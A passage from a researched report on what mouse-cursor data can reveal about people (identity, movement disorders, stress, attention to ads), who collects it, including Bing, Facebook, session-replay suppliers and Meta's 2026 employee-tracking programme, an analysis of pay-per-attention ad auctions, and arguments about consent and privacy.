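Leakage matters only if a model can recognise people by their cursor movements, and there is good evidence that it can, at least in small groups. Houssel and Leiva (2024), in *User Re-Authentication via Mouse Movements and Recurrent Neural Networks*, used recordings of ten people working on remote computers. They trained a separate recurrent network for each person to decide whether a stretch of 600 cursor positions came from that person or an impostor. The networks were right about 95% of the time, with an average AUC of 0.986. About 80 seconds of genuine movement gave promising results.

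The networks must learn whom to recognise, so each person has to appear in both the training and test data. But the researchers split the stretches of recording at random, so neighbouring parts of one work session could end up in both sets. The test therefore doesn't show how well the networks would recognise someone on another day, doing something else.

Li, Devlen and Hou (2026), in *Temporal Image Representations for Mouse Dynamics Authentication*, tested four sets of recordings, including the one with ten people. They turned every 125 mouse movements into a picture and used image networks to check who had made them. Their measure was the equal error rate, the error at the cut-off where a system rejects genuine users as often as it accepts impostors. Their lowest rates from a single picture were:

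| Recordings | People | Conditions | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balabit, tested against other users' normal sessions | 10 | Remote office work | 5.21% |
| Balabit, tested against its labelled impostor sessions | 10 | Remote office work | 12.70% |
| TWOS | 24 | A stock-trading game | 4.27% |
| ChaoShen | 28 | Everyday tasks, same mouse and monitor | 6.16% |
| DFL | 21 | Everyday tasks on their own computers | 0.59% |

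The error rate was about ten times lower when people used their own computers than when they all used the same equipment, so the model probably recognises partly the device, such as its screen size or touchpad. That would be a flaw in a password replacement, but it would matter little to a company that only wants to recognise returning visitors.

Li and colleagues judged a single picture impractical for authentication, so they averaged the scores of several. More data has usually meant fewer errors in this field. *User Authentication and Identity Inconsistency Detection via Mouse-trajectory Similarity Measurement* (2023) cites one system with an equal error rate of 1.3% after almost 38 minutes of recording, and another with 3.16% after about six seconds.

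Checking whether a person is who they claim to be is also much easier than finding them in a crowd. If a site searched 10,000 visitors for one returning person with a 5% error rate, about 500 strangers would match too. Houssel and Leiva cite a system that combines mouse and eye movements, and its F1 score fell from 93% with five users to 37% with 32. A review of web tracking, *SoK* (2025), concludes that mouse movements and similar signals can reliably distinguish users, but that researchers have only begun to test them as a general way of tracking people. For now, these signals would be most useful to a tracker that already has a short list of candidates from other data, such as an IP address.

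### Signs of disease

Some diseases of the nervous system change how people move a mouse. *Detecting neurodegenerative disorders from web search signals* (White, Doraiswamy and Horvitz, 2018) looked for Parkinson's disease in 18 months of American search logs from Bing, which Microsoft had collected to improve its search results. The researchers found 703 people who had searched for symptoms and also typed something like "just diagnosed with parkinsons", and compared them with 31.3 million people who had searched only for symptoms.

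Their model had an AUC of 0.936 with all 18 months of data, 0.863 with 12 months and 0.815 with six. When they set it to wrongly flag only 0.1% of the comparison group, it found 34.6% of the 703. That still means

$$0.001 \times 31{,}321{,}070 \approx 31{,}300$$

false alarms for about 243 correct flags, or one correct flag in 130. The real ratio may be better, because some of the people it flagged probably had Parkinson's and never said so in a search.

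The 0.936 reflects more than cursor data, because the model also used the text of the queries. Its two most important features were how soon and how often people repeated a search, followed by the number and frequency of small back-and-forth cursor movements. Movement mattered more in distinguishing 309 people with Parkinson's from 307 with essential tremor, a different condition that also makes the hands shake. The AUC was 0.92, and removing the cursor and scrolling features lowered it by 23%, the largest drop from removing any group of features.

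A controlled test needs far less time. *Computer mouse use captures ataxia and parkinsonism, enabling accurate measurement and detection* (Gajos, Reinecke and colleagues, 2019) describes a mouse test called Hevelius, given to 95 people with ataxia (a loss of coordination), 46 with Parkinson's or similar conditions, and 29 healthy people. The patients took a median of 3.1 minutes to complete it. Neurologists had diagnosed them, so the labels were much more reliable than in the Bing study.

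The models identified 91% of the people with parkinsonism and wrongly flagged none of the healthy group. For ataxia, they identified 93% and wrongly flagged 10% of the healthy group. Among 16 people whose ataxia did not yet show in a clinical examination of the arm, they identified 12. The main worry is the age gap between the healthy group, which averaged 26 years, and the parkinsonism group, which averaged 66. Gajos and colleagues adjusted for age using results from 229,017 online volunteers, but acknowledge that it may still inflate the scores.

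Researchers have since moved such tests into people's homes. *Digital Remote Assessment of Motor and Speech Changes in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, published in July 2026, asked people with this muscle-wasting disease to log in each week and click on dots as they appeared. A 2025 web test for Parkinson's asks people to trace shapes with a mouse or trackpad, and *Quantifying device type and handedness biases* examines how the device and the hand they use affect its results. People in these studies know they are taking a medical test. *Population-scale hand tremor analysis via anonymized mouse cursor signals*, which measured tremor in search-engine logs, likewise proposes that any screening service be opt-in.

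### Stress and frustration

The evidence on emotion is much weaker. *Tracking stress via the computer mouse?* (Freihaut, Göritz and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned 994 people to a stressful or an easy version of an online experiment. In the stressful version, people did a hard counting task that they believed tested their intelligence. Everyone then did the same four mouse tasks, such as clicking on circles and moving a slider.

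Only one of 59 statistical tests for an effect of stress on mouse movements remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The best model identified whether people had done the stressful version of the tasks with 59% accuracy, and most models were close to 50%. The same methods distinguished two of the mouse tasks with 100% accuracy, so the recordings clearly captured what people were doing. A limitation is that the stressful version raised people's reported stress only slightly.

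Mouse movements recorded in real workplaces are weakly associated with stress. *Computer Mouse Movements as an Indicator of Work Stress* (Banholzer, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2021) followed 70 employees for seven weeks and collected 1,829 usable recordings of up to half an hour each. Stressed employees tended to move the mouse either fast with many changes of direction or slowly with few, though neither speed nor accuracy alone was associated with stress. A typical shift toward this pattern was associated with 1.53 times the odds of stress, which would raise a 10% chance to about 15%. The researchers withheld the raw recordings, partly because mouse movements could identify the employees.

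Stress detection from mouse and keyboard data looks better in the laboratory than in real work. In *An interpretable machine learning approach to multimodal stress detection*, a 2023 study of simulated office work, models using these data reached an F1 score of 0.625 for perceived stress. The study had 90 participants, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss model detects stress from how we click and type*. Naegelin, Weibel and colleagues (2025) got poor results when they tried to detect stress in people's actual work. In their paper *One does not fit all*, the predictions of a single model for everyone had a correlation of just 0.078 with reported stress. Separate models for each person reached 0.188 with mouse and keyboard data, and 0.296 after the researchers had picked the best models and features.

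Frustration may be easier to detect than stress, because it has an immediate cause on the screen. *The Frustrometer* (Ellemose, Wanner and colleagues, 2026) recorded 14 people analysing data on interactive charts. Mouse and gaze data predicted frustration better than bodily signals did, and for some participants mouse movements alone correlated strongly with it. The sample is too small to rely on, but the result justifies a larger study. The analytics supplier FullStory already treats a "thrashed cursor" as a sign of frustration, according to *Machine Learning to Predict Digital Frustration from Clickstream Data* (2025), though someone may shake the mouse just to find the pointer.

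### What a few seconds of browsing give away

Most of the strong results need more than an ordinary page visit provides. The table ranks the inferences from the best supported to the least:

| Inference | Recording behind the evidence | Shown on a few seconds of ordinary browsing? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a known person is at the mouse | Earlier recordings of that person, then dense new ones | No, and only in groups of up to 28 |
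| Movement disorders, in a set test | Two to six minutes of clicking on targets | No |
| Parkinson's disease, from search logs | Months of cursor data and queries | No |
| Age group | About four seconds on a results page | Yes, in one study |
| Gender | About four seconds on a results page | Weakly, in the same study |
| Stress or frustration | Minutes to weeks, often with other sensors | No |

The evidence is strongest for recognizing individuals from their cursor movements, because researchers know for certain who was holding the mouse and several teams have found the effect in different recordings. Estimating age takes very little data, but the evidence for it is weaker because it comes from a single small test.

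What a recording can reveal depends as much on how often the script records the cursor as on how long the visit lasts. Parkinson's tremor usually repeats four to six times a second, and measuring it takes at least two positions per cycle. The script in the advertising experiment stored fewer than seven positions a second, so it could not have measured anything faster than about 3.3 cycles a second. Collecting 125 movements at that rate would take about five visits of average length, and the gaps between positions would hide much of the variation in speed that helped Li and colleagues tell people apart. A script that stores every cursor event in Chrome could collect 125 movements in about two seconds of continuous movement.

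## Who collects cursor data and what they use it for

Several large companies have acknowledged recording cursor movements, but they have published much less about what they infer from the data. Microsoft described its recording in research papers, Facebook in written answers to the US Senate, and Facebook's parent company, Meta, in memos to staff. Research papers and patents show what else a company could do with such data, but that is weaker evidence than an account of what it does.

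### Search engines

Microsoft has published the most detail. In the 2011 study of cursor movements on Bing, a script sent cursor data to a server every two seconds and again when the person left the page. Each record held the cursor's position, the time, the search result or link under the cursor, the text of the query and a cookie identifier. Microsoft could therefore connect every trajectory to a particular search and to a browser it might recognize on later visits.

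Huang and colleagues tested whether hovering could help to judge search results, especially when nobody clicked. They took 1,290 pairs of a query and a result, which trained judges had rated on a five-point scale from "Bad" to "Perfect", and compared the ratings with what searchers had done. In the table, the hover rate is the share of searches for a query in which the cursor passed over the result.

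| Searchers' behaviour | Correlation with the ratings, queries with clicks (1,194 pairs) | Correlation with the ratings, queries without clicks (96 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 0.42 | none |
| Hover rate | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| All measures combined | 0.49 | 0.28 |

Hovers were most useful for rare searches. For pairs that appeared fewer than five times in the data, hovering had a correlation of 0.45 with the ratings, and clicking had 0.35. For more common pairs, hovering and clicking did about equally well. The result for queries without clicks is much weaker, since a correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in the ratings. That correlation also comes from a formula fitted to 96 pairs, so it would probably be lower on new ones.

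What a hover indicates also depends on the result's position on the page. People who hovered over the first result and moved away were less likely to click it later, but hovering over results further down made a later click more likely. A search engine that counted every hover as a sign of interest would misjudge its top results.

The researchers also tried to distinguish searches answered on the results page itself from searches that failed. They selected 859 short questions that had ended without a click. One researcher checked whether any result the cursor had hovered over contained the answer, and found the answer in 184 cases. In those searches the cursor travelled 1,084 pixels on average, compared with 1,521 in the others, and it moved more slowly. The study did not test whether these average differences could be used to classify a single search. The labels also depended on the cursor,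 so if someone read the answer without moving the mouse over it, the study counted the search as a failure.

All of those searchers worked for Microsoft, but the company soon recorded other people too. *Large-Scale Analysis of Individual and Task Differences* (Buscher, White and colleagues, 2012) used more than 1.8 million Bing searches by outside users, a small fraction of Bing's traffic, collected over 13 days in May and June 2011. A script checked the cursor four times a second and stored its position if it had moved more than eight pixels. The script also logged scrolling, window size, where people selected text, and the position and size of each main part of the page, so it collected nearly everything a model like AdSight needs.

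The 2011 study used cursor movements to judge search results. Buscher and colleagues later used them to group searchers by how they examined a page, and suggested that a search engine could adapt its help to each group.

Microsoft's recording did not end with these experiments, since the Bing logs behind the 2018 study of Parkinson's disease also included cursor movements.

It is less clear how much cursor data affects the results people see. *Improving Searcher Models Using Mouse Cursor Activity*, a follow-up from Microsoft, found that hovering and scrolling improved predictions of future clicks on higher-ranked results. A patent document, *Cursor Activity Evaluation For Search Result Enhancement*, claims a method that extracts events from cursor data, matches them to a model of the user's intent and uses the match to adjust the next results page. Companies patent many methods they never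 use, so the document is evidence only of interest in the method. Similarly, Google's 2013 laboratory study of 31 participants doesn't show whether Google tracks cursors outside the lab.

### Facebook's answer to the Senate

Facebook's clearest statement that it tracks cursor movements came in more than 450 pages of written answers to US senators, which it sent after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to the Senate in April 2018. According to TechSpot's *Facebook releases over 450 pages of answers to Senators' questions*, the behaviour that Facebook tracks on people's devices includes "mouse movements (which can help distinguish humans from bots)".

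The statement establishes that Facebook collected the data and gives bot detection as one reason. Detecting bots doesn't require estimating attention, because a site can look for signs of a simple program, such as clicking a button without first moving the cursor there or moving the cursor in a perfectly straight line. But the statement doesn't rule out other uses.

In October 2013, Facebook's head of analytics, Ken Rudin, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company was testing ways to record how long a cursor hovered over part of a page, and that such data might help it target advertising. The test does not show that Facebook went on to choose advertisements that way.

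### Session replay suppliers

Microsoft and Facebook recorded visitors' cursor movements on their own sites, while session replay suppliers record them on their customers' sites. In 2017, Steven Englehardt, Gunes Acar and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University looked for seven of these suppliers on the 50,000 most visited websites and found at least one in use on 482 of them, or just under 1%.

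A later count was much higher. In 2020 The Markup, an American news organisation, scanned about 80,000 popular sites and found that 15% loaded a script from a known session recorder. A loaded script did not necessarily record the visit, so the two figures measure different things. Both are also too old to be good estimates for 2026.

The Princeton team also examined what the recordings contained. The website of Walgreens, an American pharmacy chain, sent the supplier FullStory customers' names along with their prescriptions and medical conditions, even though Walgreens had marked many fields for exclusion. The clothing shop Bonobos sent FullStory full credit card details. In 2020 the team published further work on other ways outside scripts extract personal data from the pages that include them.

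The problem persisted two years later, when Asuman Senol, Acar and colleagues examined 100,000 leading sites for *Leaky Forms* (2022). On 1,844 of the sites when visited from the European Union, and 2,950 when visited from the United States, tracking companies received email addresses that had been typed into a form but not submitted. On 52 sites, replay scripts also collected passwords, apparently by accident.

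These leaks involved text rather than cursor movements, but the same recording holds both. Once a supplier has a customer's name or email address, the cursor trajectory from that visit is no longer anonymous.

Suppliers sell session replay mainly for finding faults in a site's design, though FullStory also looks for signs of frustration. The prevalence studies did not count how many suppliers estimate whether a visitor noticed something.

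### An auction that charges for attention

Websites usually charge advertisers for each impression (each time the advertisement appears) or each click. Neither method suits a company that mainly wants people to know its name. Arapakis and colleagues therefore proposed a pay-per-attention auction and developed their cursor model to make it possible.

Their auction sells one advertising slot. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, multiplied by the probability that the visitor notices the advertisement. To know what to bid, an advertiser has to work out what being noticed is worth:

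$$\text{VPA} = \left[x\gamma + (1-x)q\right]v$$

VPA stands for value per attention. A share $x$ of the people who notice the advertisement click it. The chance of a sale is $\gamma$ after a click and $q$ when someone notices the advertisement without clicking. The advertiser earns $v$ from a sale.

Take two invented watch shops, Alba and Borea, that each earn $100 per sale. For both, 10% of the people who notice the advertisement click it. Alba sells to 2% of those who click and 0.5% of those who only notice. Borea sells to 4% and 0.1%. Being noticed is then worth

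$$(0.1 \times 0.02 + 0.9 \times 0.005) \times 100 = 0.65 \text{ dollars}$$

to Alba, and 49 cents to Borea by the same calculation. If both bid these amounts and 60% of visitors notice the advertisement, Alba wins and pays an average of 0.6 × 49 = 29.4 cents per visit.

#### Why honest bids are best

Alba cannot gain by bidding anything other than 65 cents, because its bid decides only whether it wins, and Borea's bid sets the price. If Alba bid 80 cents, the outcome would change only if Borea had bid between 65 and 80 cents, and Alba would then pay more for attention than it was worth. If Alba bid 50 cents, the outcome would change only if Borea had bid between 50 and 65 cents, and Alba would then lose a slot it could have had at a profit. The same is true of auctions that charge by the impression or by the click, as long as advertisers correctly calculate what an impression or a click is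 worth.

When they do, all three auctions earn the site the same amount. Alba gets one click for every ten people who notice its advertisement, so it would bid $6.50 per click, and Borea would bid $4.90. The price per click is ten times the price per person who notices, but Alba pays it a tenth as often.

The advantage of charging for attention depends on advertisers getting this calculation wrong. A shop that pays by the click may think only about the sales that clicks bring and forget the people who see the advertisement and buy later. According to Arapakis and colleagues, the bidding tutorials of the most prominent advertising platforms leave out those later sales too. Alba would then bid only $2 per click and Borea $4:

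| What the site charges for | Alba's bid | Borea's bid | Winner | Site's income from 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | $0.65 | $0.49 | Alba | $294 |
| Clicks, if bids include later sales | $6.50 | $4.90 | Alba | $294 |
| Clicks, if bids ignore later sales | $2.00 | $4.00 | Borea | $120 |

Arapakis and colleagues also simulated such auctions, using the range of attention probabilities from their online experiment. They report that charging for attention would earn more in "relevant economic settings", and state that it would never earn less.

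The second claim is too strong, as their own formulas show. Suppose 50% of visitors notice Alba's advertisement and 70% notice Borea's. Alba still wins the attention auction, with its bid of 65 cents against Borea's 49, and the site earns 0.5 × 49 = 24.5 cents per visit. In an auction that charges by the impression, Alba would bid 32.5 cents and Borea 34.3. Borea would win and pay 32.5 cents, so the site would earn about a third more and the slot would go to the shop that values it more. Charging for attention does better when the advertisers who value attention most also have the most noticeable advertisements, which may be common but isn't guaranteed. A site could reduce the problem by multiplying each bid by the predicted chance that visitors notice the advertisement before it picks a winner, much as Google weights bids by a quality score.

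#### When the predictions are wrong

The proof that honest bidding is best assumes that everyone knows the true probability of attention. A real site would have only a model's estimate. If $p$ is the true probability, $\hat{p}$ the estimate and $b$ the second-highest bid, the winner's average profit per visit is

$$p \times \text{VPA} - \hat{p} \times b$$

The best bid is therefore VPA multiplied by $p/\hat{p}$, which equals the honest bid only when the estimate is right.

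Suppose the model puts the probability at 75% when it is really 60%. If both shops know about the error, they will cut their bids by a fifth, and the site will earn $294 from 1,000 visits as before. If they don't know, the site will charge Alba $367.50, or 25% too much. This may be the scheme's most serious weakness, because the site runs the model and profits when it overestimates, and advertisers can't check where thousands of strangers looked.

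Errors that affect only one advertiser can also change who wins. If the model estimates that 40% of visitors notice Borea's advertisement when 60% do, Borea gets a third of the attention it receives for free. It can then afford to bid up to 73.5 cents and would beat Alba, even though the slot is worth more to Alba. Advertisers would have a reason to design advertisements that people notice without moving the mouse.

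The total bill can be right even if the model is wrong about many individual visitors. The total's accuracy depends on calibration, which means that the predicted probabilities match the share of visitors who notice the advertisement. If 60% of visitors noticed it, a model that gave every visitor a probability of 0.6 would produce the right total.

A site that charged advertisers full price for every visitor classified as "noticed" could overcharge them. For display ads at the top left, the paper's recurrent network did no better than labelling everyone "noticed", and only about 73% of the people who gave a definite answer had noticed the ad. Charging for all of them would inflate the bill by 37%.

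### Cursor signals in the trade's own standards

The advertising industry already measures attention, and EMARKETER lists cursor placement as one of the signals. In their 2025 guidelines, the IAB and the MRC recognise four broad approaches: data signals from the device or page, visual tracking such as eye tracking, physiological measurement, and panels or surveys. Cursor trajectories would fall under data signals, along with scrolling and how long an advertisement stays on screen.

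This does not mean that measurement companies run models like AdSight, because "cursor placement" could refer to a whole trajectory or just to a count of hovers. In the 2020 experiment, hover counts predicted attention no better than guessing.

Independent audits would help with the incentive problem in the auction. An advertiser has more reason to trust an attention score that an outside body has checked against eye tracking than one that comes only from the site charging for the advertisement. The audit would have to cover each type of page and advertisement, because a model can be well calibrated for one type and not for another.

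### Employers and Meta's tracking programme

An employer can record far more than a website because it controls the whole computer. Some employers treat mouse and keyboard activity as evidence that people are working. In 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees over simulated keyboard activity, according to its filings with an industry regulator. Activity is a poor measure of attention. Someone reading a long contract may not touch the mouse for several minutes, and a cheap device that jiggles the mouse can make an absent employee appear to be working.

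The largest recent dispute over recording staff began in April 2026, when Meta told employees in the United States that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, along with some screenshots. The stated purpose of the programme, the Model Capability Initiative, was to train AI, not to measure attention. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* that Meta's models had trouble with basic tasks such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, so the company wanted examples of people doing these things in their ordinary work.

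Meta said it would use the data only to train AI. Profit's *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) adds that the company promised to keep it out of performance reviews. Such promises matter because the recordings would allow other uses. Software that learns to operate a computer needs a record of what was on the screen and what the person did next. Somebody could later use the same record to try to estimate what an employee had noticed, read or ignored.

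Meta's programme collected more data than the company first disclosed. According to Allwork.Space's *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, the tool tracked more than 200 apps and websites. It also captured emails and direct messages that colleagues outside the United States sent to American staff. Some employees complained that it had used up their monthly home internet allowance within days.

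One employee analysed the tool's log files and concluded that it also captured web addresses, code changes and anything people copied and pasted, and stored all this unencrypted. Other employees repeated the analysis. A Meta spokesperson called the conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to answer questions about the specific claims, so it is unclear which ones Meta disputes.

Meta told staff that it would separate the data from identifying information, and that it therefore could not find or delete one person's records. The separation offers less protection than it may seem to, because a message often names its sender or makes the sender obvious, even when the file has no name attached. Mouse movements can also help identify people within a small group, although nobody has shown this for a workforce as large as Meta's.

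#### Protest and suspension

At first, Meta gave employees no way to opt out. By early June, more than 1,500 had signed a petition against the programme, according to *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). Employees worried that the tool would record passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and that Meta would use their work to build software that could replace them.

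Meta then let employees pause the tracker for 30 minutes and let some of them request an exemption, according to a memo described in Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026). A pause protects only what people know beforehand is sensitive. It would help someone about to open a bank statement, but not someone who receives an unexpected message about a colleague's illness.

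On 22 June Meta suspended the whole programme after finding that employees across the company could read some of the data. Stan (2026), in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*, reports that the exposed material included private conversations, transcriptions and performance data. Meta was therefore holding much more than cursor movements. The performance data does not prove that Meta broke its promise about reviews, since a tool that records screens and messages will pick up whatever appears in them.

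Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said in an interview filmed in late June that a researcher had put a processed version of the data in the wrong place, according to The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*. There was no outside intrusion, and Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any of the data.

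Bosworth also said that Meta widened the opt-outs because the programme had been gathering too much similar data, and training an AI model requires variety. That explanation is probably incomplete, because the change followed weeks of protest. If it is right, though, it weakens the case for the original design. Thousands of recordings of people choosing from the same menus would have done little to improve the model, while increasing the amount of private information that Meta had to protect.

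The programme was still suspended in mid-September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). By then more than 1,800 employees had signed the petition to scrap it. Meta said it had not cancelled the programme and that taking part would be optional if it returned. The company has not said whether it trained any models on the recordings, and Bosworth did not say what would happen to the existing recordings.

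## Whether hidden attention inference needs consent

Meta's employees could protest because the company had told them about the recording. Visitors to a website rarely get that chance, since nothing on the page shows that the site is estimating what they notice. If a site ought to ask them first, it also has to decide whether to ask permission for the recording, the conclusions it draws, or both.

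### Agreeing to a recording

Suppose a visitor accepts a notice saying that a news site records mouse movements to improve its pages. The site later runs a model on the recording and infers that she noticed an advertisement for debt advice. She agreed to the recording, but nobody told her that the site would use it to infer what she noticed.

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, argues that such an agreement means very little. Mouse clicks and raw sensor readings are what Nissenbaum calls "data primitives", records that mean nothing to most people until somebody interprets them. Nissenbaum compares them to an impression in wet sand, where a walker sees a footprint but a skilled tracker might see that the person was limping, or even recognise an escaped prisoner. Relying on people's consent to primitives "makes a mockery of choice", because people can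 only choose something they understand.

Nissenbaum (2011) argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that clearer notices would not solve this, because people cannot grasp every relevant fact when they agree. Even the people who collect cursor data may not know what they will use it for. For example, researchers made the online advertising recordings to study attention, and later used them to guess age and gender.

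One argument against requiring consent is that people often draw conclusions about each other without asking. For example, a waiter might bring the bill after seeing a customer glance at the clock. Websites also make inferences whenever they rank search results or block bots, and they could hardly ask permission each time.

This is a good objection to a general rule, but not to a narrow one. A site that plans to estimate whether visitors notice advertisements can tell them so in one sentence. The original consent cannot cover inferences that nobody had in mind when the recording began, such as whether a visitor shows signs of Parkinson's disease, so the site would have to ask again before using old recordings to make them.

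### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum's wider theory, contextual integrity, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, not as secrecy. Patients lose no privacy by describing an illness to a doctor, but they do if the doctor tells their employer. The theory describes each flow by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes, such as "in confidence" or "with consent").

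Applied to the debt advertisement, it shows how much an inference differs from a click:

| | The visitor clicks the advertisement | A tracking company infers that she noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The visitor | The visitor |
| Sender | The visitor | The site, through a script |
| Recipient | The debt adviser | The tracking company, and perhaps advertisers |
| Type of information | A request to know more | An estimate of what caught her eye |
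| Transmission principle | By her own choice | Without her knowledge |

A departure from existing norms counts against a new practice but does not settle whether it is acceptable. The theory then considers who gains and loses, how the practice affects values such as autonomy, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. Attention inference would probably serve those purposes less well on a health charity's site, where people need to read freely, than in an online shop. *Session Replay Scripts* (2022) applied the theory to session replay and concluded that it violates norms about what information is appropriate to collect and where it goes.

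In Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, consent is only one possible transmission principle, or condition under which information may be shared, so it is not always necessary or sufficient. Cursor data is a hard case for the theory because people have norms about illness and money but hardly any about screen coordinates. Nissenbaum acknowledges this problem and offers no complete solution, but would require companies to prove that their inferences do no harm.

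### A right to reasonable inferences

*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) proposes a new right in European data protection law that would cover "high-risk" inferences. Before drawing such inferences on a large scale, a company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for them and why the inferences are relevant and acceptable for its purpose. It would also have to show that its data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could challenge unreasonable inferences.

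A site would struggle to justify labelling individual visitors this way, because the best-ranking models from the 2020 experiment were barely more accurate than assuming that everyone had noticed. It could defend an estimate for its whole audience more easily.

It is unclear whether attention inference would count as high-risk. Wachter and Mittelstadt list a study that predicted searchers' satisfaction from mouse movements among potentially invasive applications. But their introduction describes high-risk inferences as those that invade privacy or damage reputation, or that are hard to verify and feed into important decisions, while a later passage joins these two conditions with "and". If an inference has to meet both, estimating what someone noticed would count only when it affected an important decision, such as one about a loan or a job. Using the estimate to price an advertisement would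 probably not qualify.

Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposed right to reasonable inferences would add to consent. They still want companies to get explicit consent before collecting personal data, but they think what companies infer from the data afterwards is the bigger problem.

### Looks that nobody chose

People cannot control what their gaze reveals the way they control what they type into a search box, because they do not choose everything they look at. In the 2025 laboratory recordings by Latifzadeh and colleagues, an average visit lasted 22 seconds and contained 84 fixations, or nearly four a second, which is too many for anyone to decide on one by one.

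People would have to know that their mouse movements mattered before they had reason to control them, and few would monitor those movements while browsing. This weakens the reply that the site records the hand, which people can control.

A better reply is that involuntary looks reveal little. If a flashing banner catches almost everyone's eye, noticing it is better evidence about the banner than about the person. The risk is then that a company mistakes an accidental glance for interest and, for example, spends weeks showing someone debt advertisements because they glanced at one. Telling people about the inference would at least let them correct it.

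### Deterrence and manipulation

People may avoid reading about an illness or a political movement if they think someone is recording what they look at. As evidence of this self-censorship, Wachter and Mittelstadt cite a 2013 PEN America report on American writers and a 2016 paper by Jonathon Penney on Wikipedia use. Both are about online or government surveillance, not cursor tracking. Leiva and colleagues also warn that surveillance can discourage people from researching a topic, but they did not measure the effect.

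Covert inference cannot deter visitors who have never heard of it, so a prominent notice might put off more readers than the hidden practice does. This complicates the argument that requiring consent protects people's freedom to read. An easy way to refuse should reduce the problem, provided people trust the site to respect their choice.

Attention data could help a company manipulate people. For example, a subscription service might find that most visitors notice the "cancel" link at the top of a page but miss it at the bottom, and move it to the bottom. Wachter and Mittelstadt warn that companies can use inferences to nudge and manipulate people, but do not measure how much attention data would add. It could add little, because the service could already test both positions by counting cancellations.

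Consent would not help much here. The service could use data from the 10% of visitors who agreed to tracking to learn where to hide the link, then hide it there for everyone. A rule against misleading page designs would also protect the people who refused.

### A glance and a record

A website that infers attention from cursor movements differs from a shop assistant who notices a customer looking at watches. The customer can see the assistant and walk away, and the assistant will probably forget. Nissenbaum argues that ten people seeing the contents of a shopping cart on ten occasions is different from one party recording and storing them all. A website can track all its visitors at once, store a million cursor trajectories on a memory stick and analyse them again when better models appear.

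The contrast is not always so sharp, since a good shop assistant remembers regular customers for years and a site may be unable to identify its visitors. A script could also estimate attention inside the browser, send only the result to be added to a daily total, and discard the cursor trajectory. The site would still monitor everyone, but it would have no record to reanalyse. The worry about permanence therefore supports prompt deletion at least as strongly as it supports consent.

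### The case against asking

A cursor trajectory doesn't capture a person's face, voice or living room, as a webcam could. Site owners usually want to learn about the page rather than the person. Publishers typically use session replay to understand how visitors navigate a site, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Session Replay Scripts*.

Visitors can benefit from sites inferring their attention from cursor movements. Arapakis and Leiva expect attention predictions to help search engines redesign parts of the results page and to make advertising auctions more transparent to bidders. When a search ends without a click, cursor movements may be the only sign of whether the page helped.

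Asking for consent also has drawbacks. The data will leave out people who refuse, so if older people refuse more often, the site will improve its pages mainly for younger people. Constant requests may also teach people to agree without reading, and consent given that way doesn't protect them.

Leiva and colleagues warned about the privacy risks of mouse tracking but do not want websites to give it up. They would prefer sites to track people by category, if at all, and to build detailed individual profiles only with explicit consent.

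The claim that cursor data is mundane is the weakest part of this case. Nissenbaum points out that Social Security numbers and records of who phoned whom once seemed fairly harmless too. Americans demanded tighter limits after identity fraud and Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government surveillance showed how others could use them. The comparison with a camera is partly fair, but a browser requires the user's permission before turning on the camera.

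Aggregate use is a much better defence if the site keeps only totals. Many sites could keep more, because recording companies supply both heatmaps and complete recordings of individual visitors, as *Data Exfiltration by Hotjar Revisited* (2023) notes. Leaving out names does not remove every concern. Wachter and Mittelstadt repeat an example of a shopping cart that recommends products based on its contents and how fast the customer pushes it. The cart can influence the customer without identifying them, and a page that reacted to cursor movements could do the same.

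Whether a site needs consent should depend on what it does with the cursor data. A plain notice is probably enough if the site counts how many people missed a button and then deletes the cursor trajectories. If it stores a conclusion about a particular visitor or passes it to another company, it should first get the visitor's consent, and the request should name the conclusion.

### What people know and accept

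*Data Exfiltration by Hotjar Revisited* reports, citing earlier work, that visitors are typically unaware of how closely session recording monitors them. Privacy policies do not always disclose the recording. In a check of 300 Japanese websites, 56 policies did not mention the session replay service.

Most of the older surveys cited by Leiva and colleagues are about targeted advertising in general. People found it useful for pointing out relevant things, but the data collection behind it alarmed them. In a 2017 study, people were more concerned about advertisements targeted by age, gender or race than about those targeted by interests. They might therefore object more to a model that predicts their age than to one that predicts which advertisement they noticed, though the study did not cover either.

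Survey researchers have more direct evidence because they also record mouse movements. They call these paradata, meaning data about how someone fills in a questionnaire. GESIS (2020), a guideline from a German social science institute, describes a continuing debate about whether to tell respondents about these data.

In a 2023 experiment, people said whether they would take part in surveys described to them. Fewer were willing when the survey included mouse tracking. But when people could accept or refuse the tracking separately, fewer agreed to both the survey and the tracking than when a single request covered the two. Explaining why the data was collected did not increase willingness, and sometimes reduced it.

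Kunz found that adequate information about what paradata are and why researchers use them was important to people's attitudes. Both findings can be right, since one is about opinions of paradata in general and the other is about willingness to accept mouse tracking in a particular survey. Neither study observed people deciding whether to accept tracking on a commercial site.

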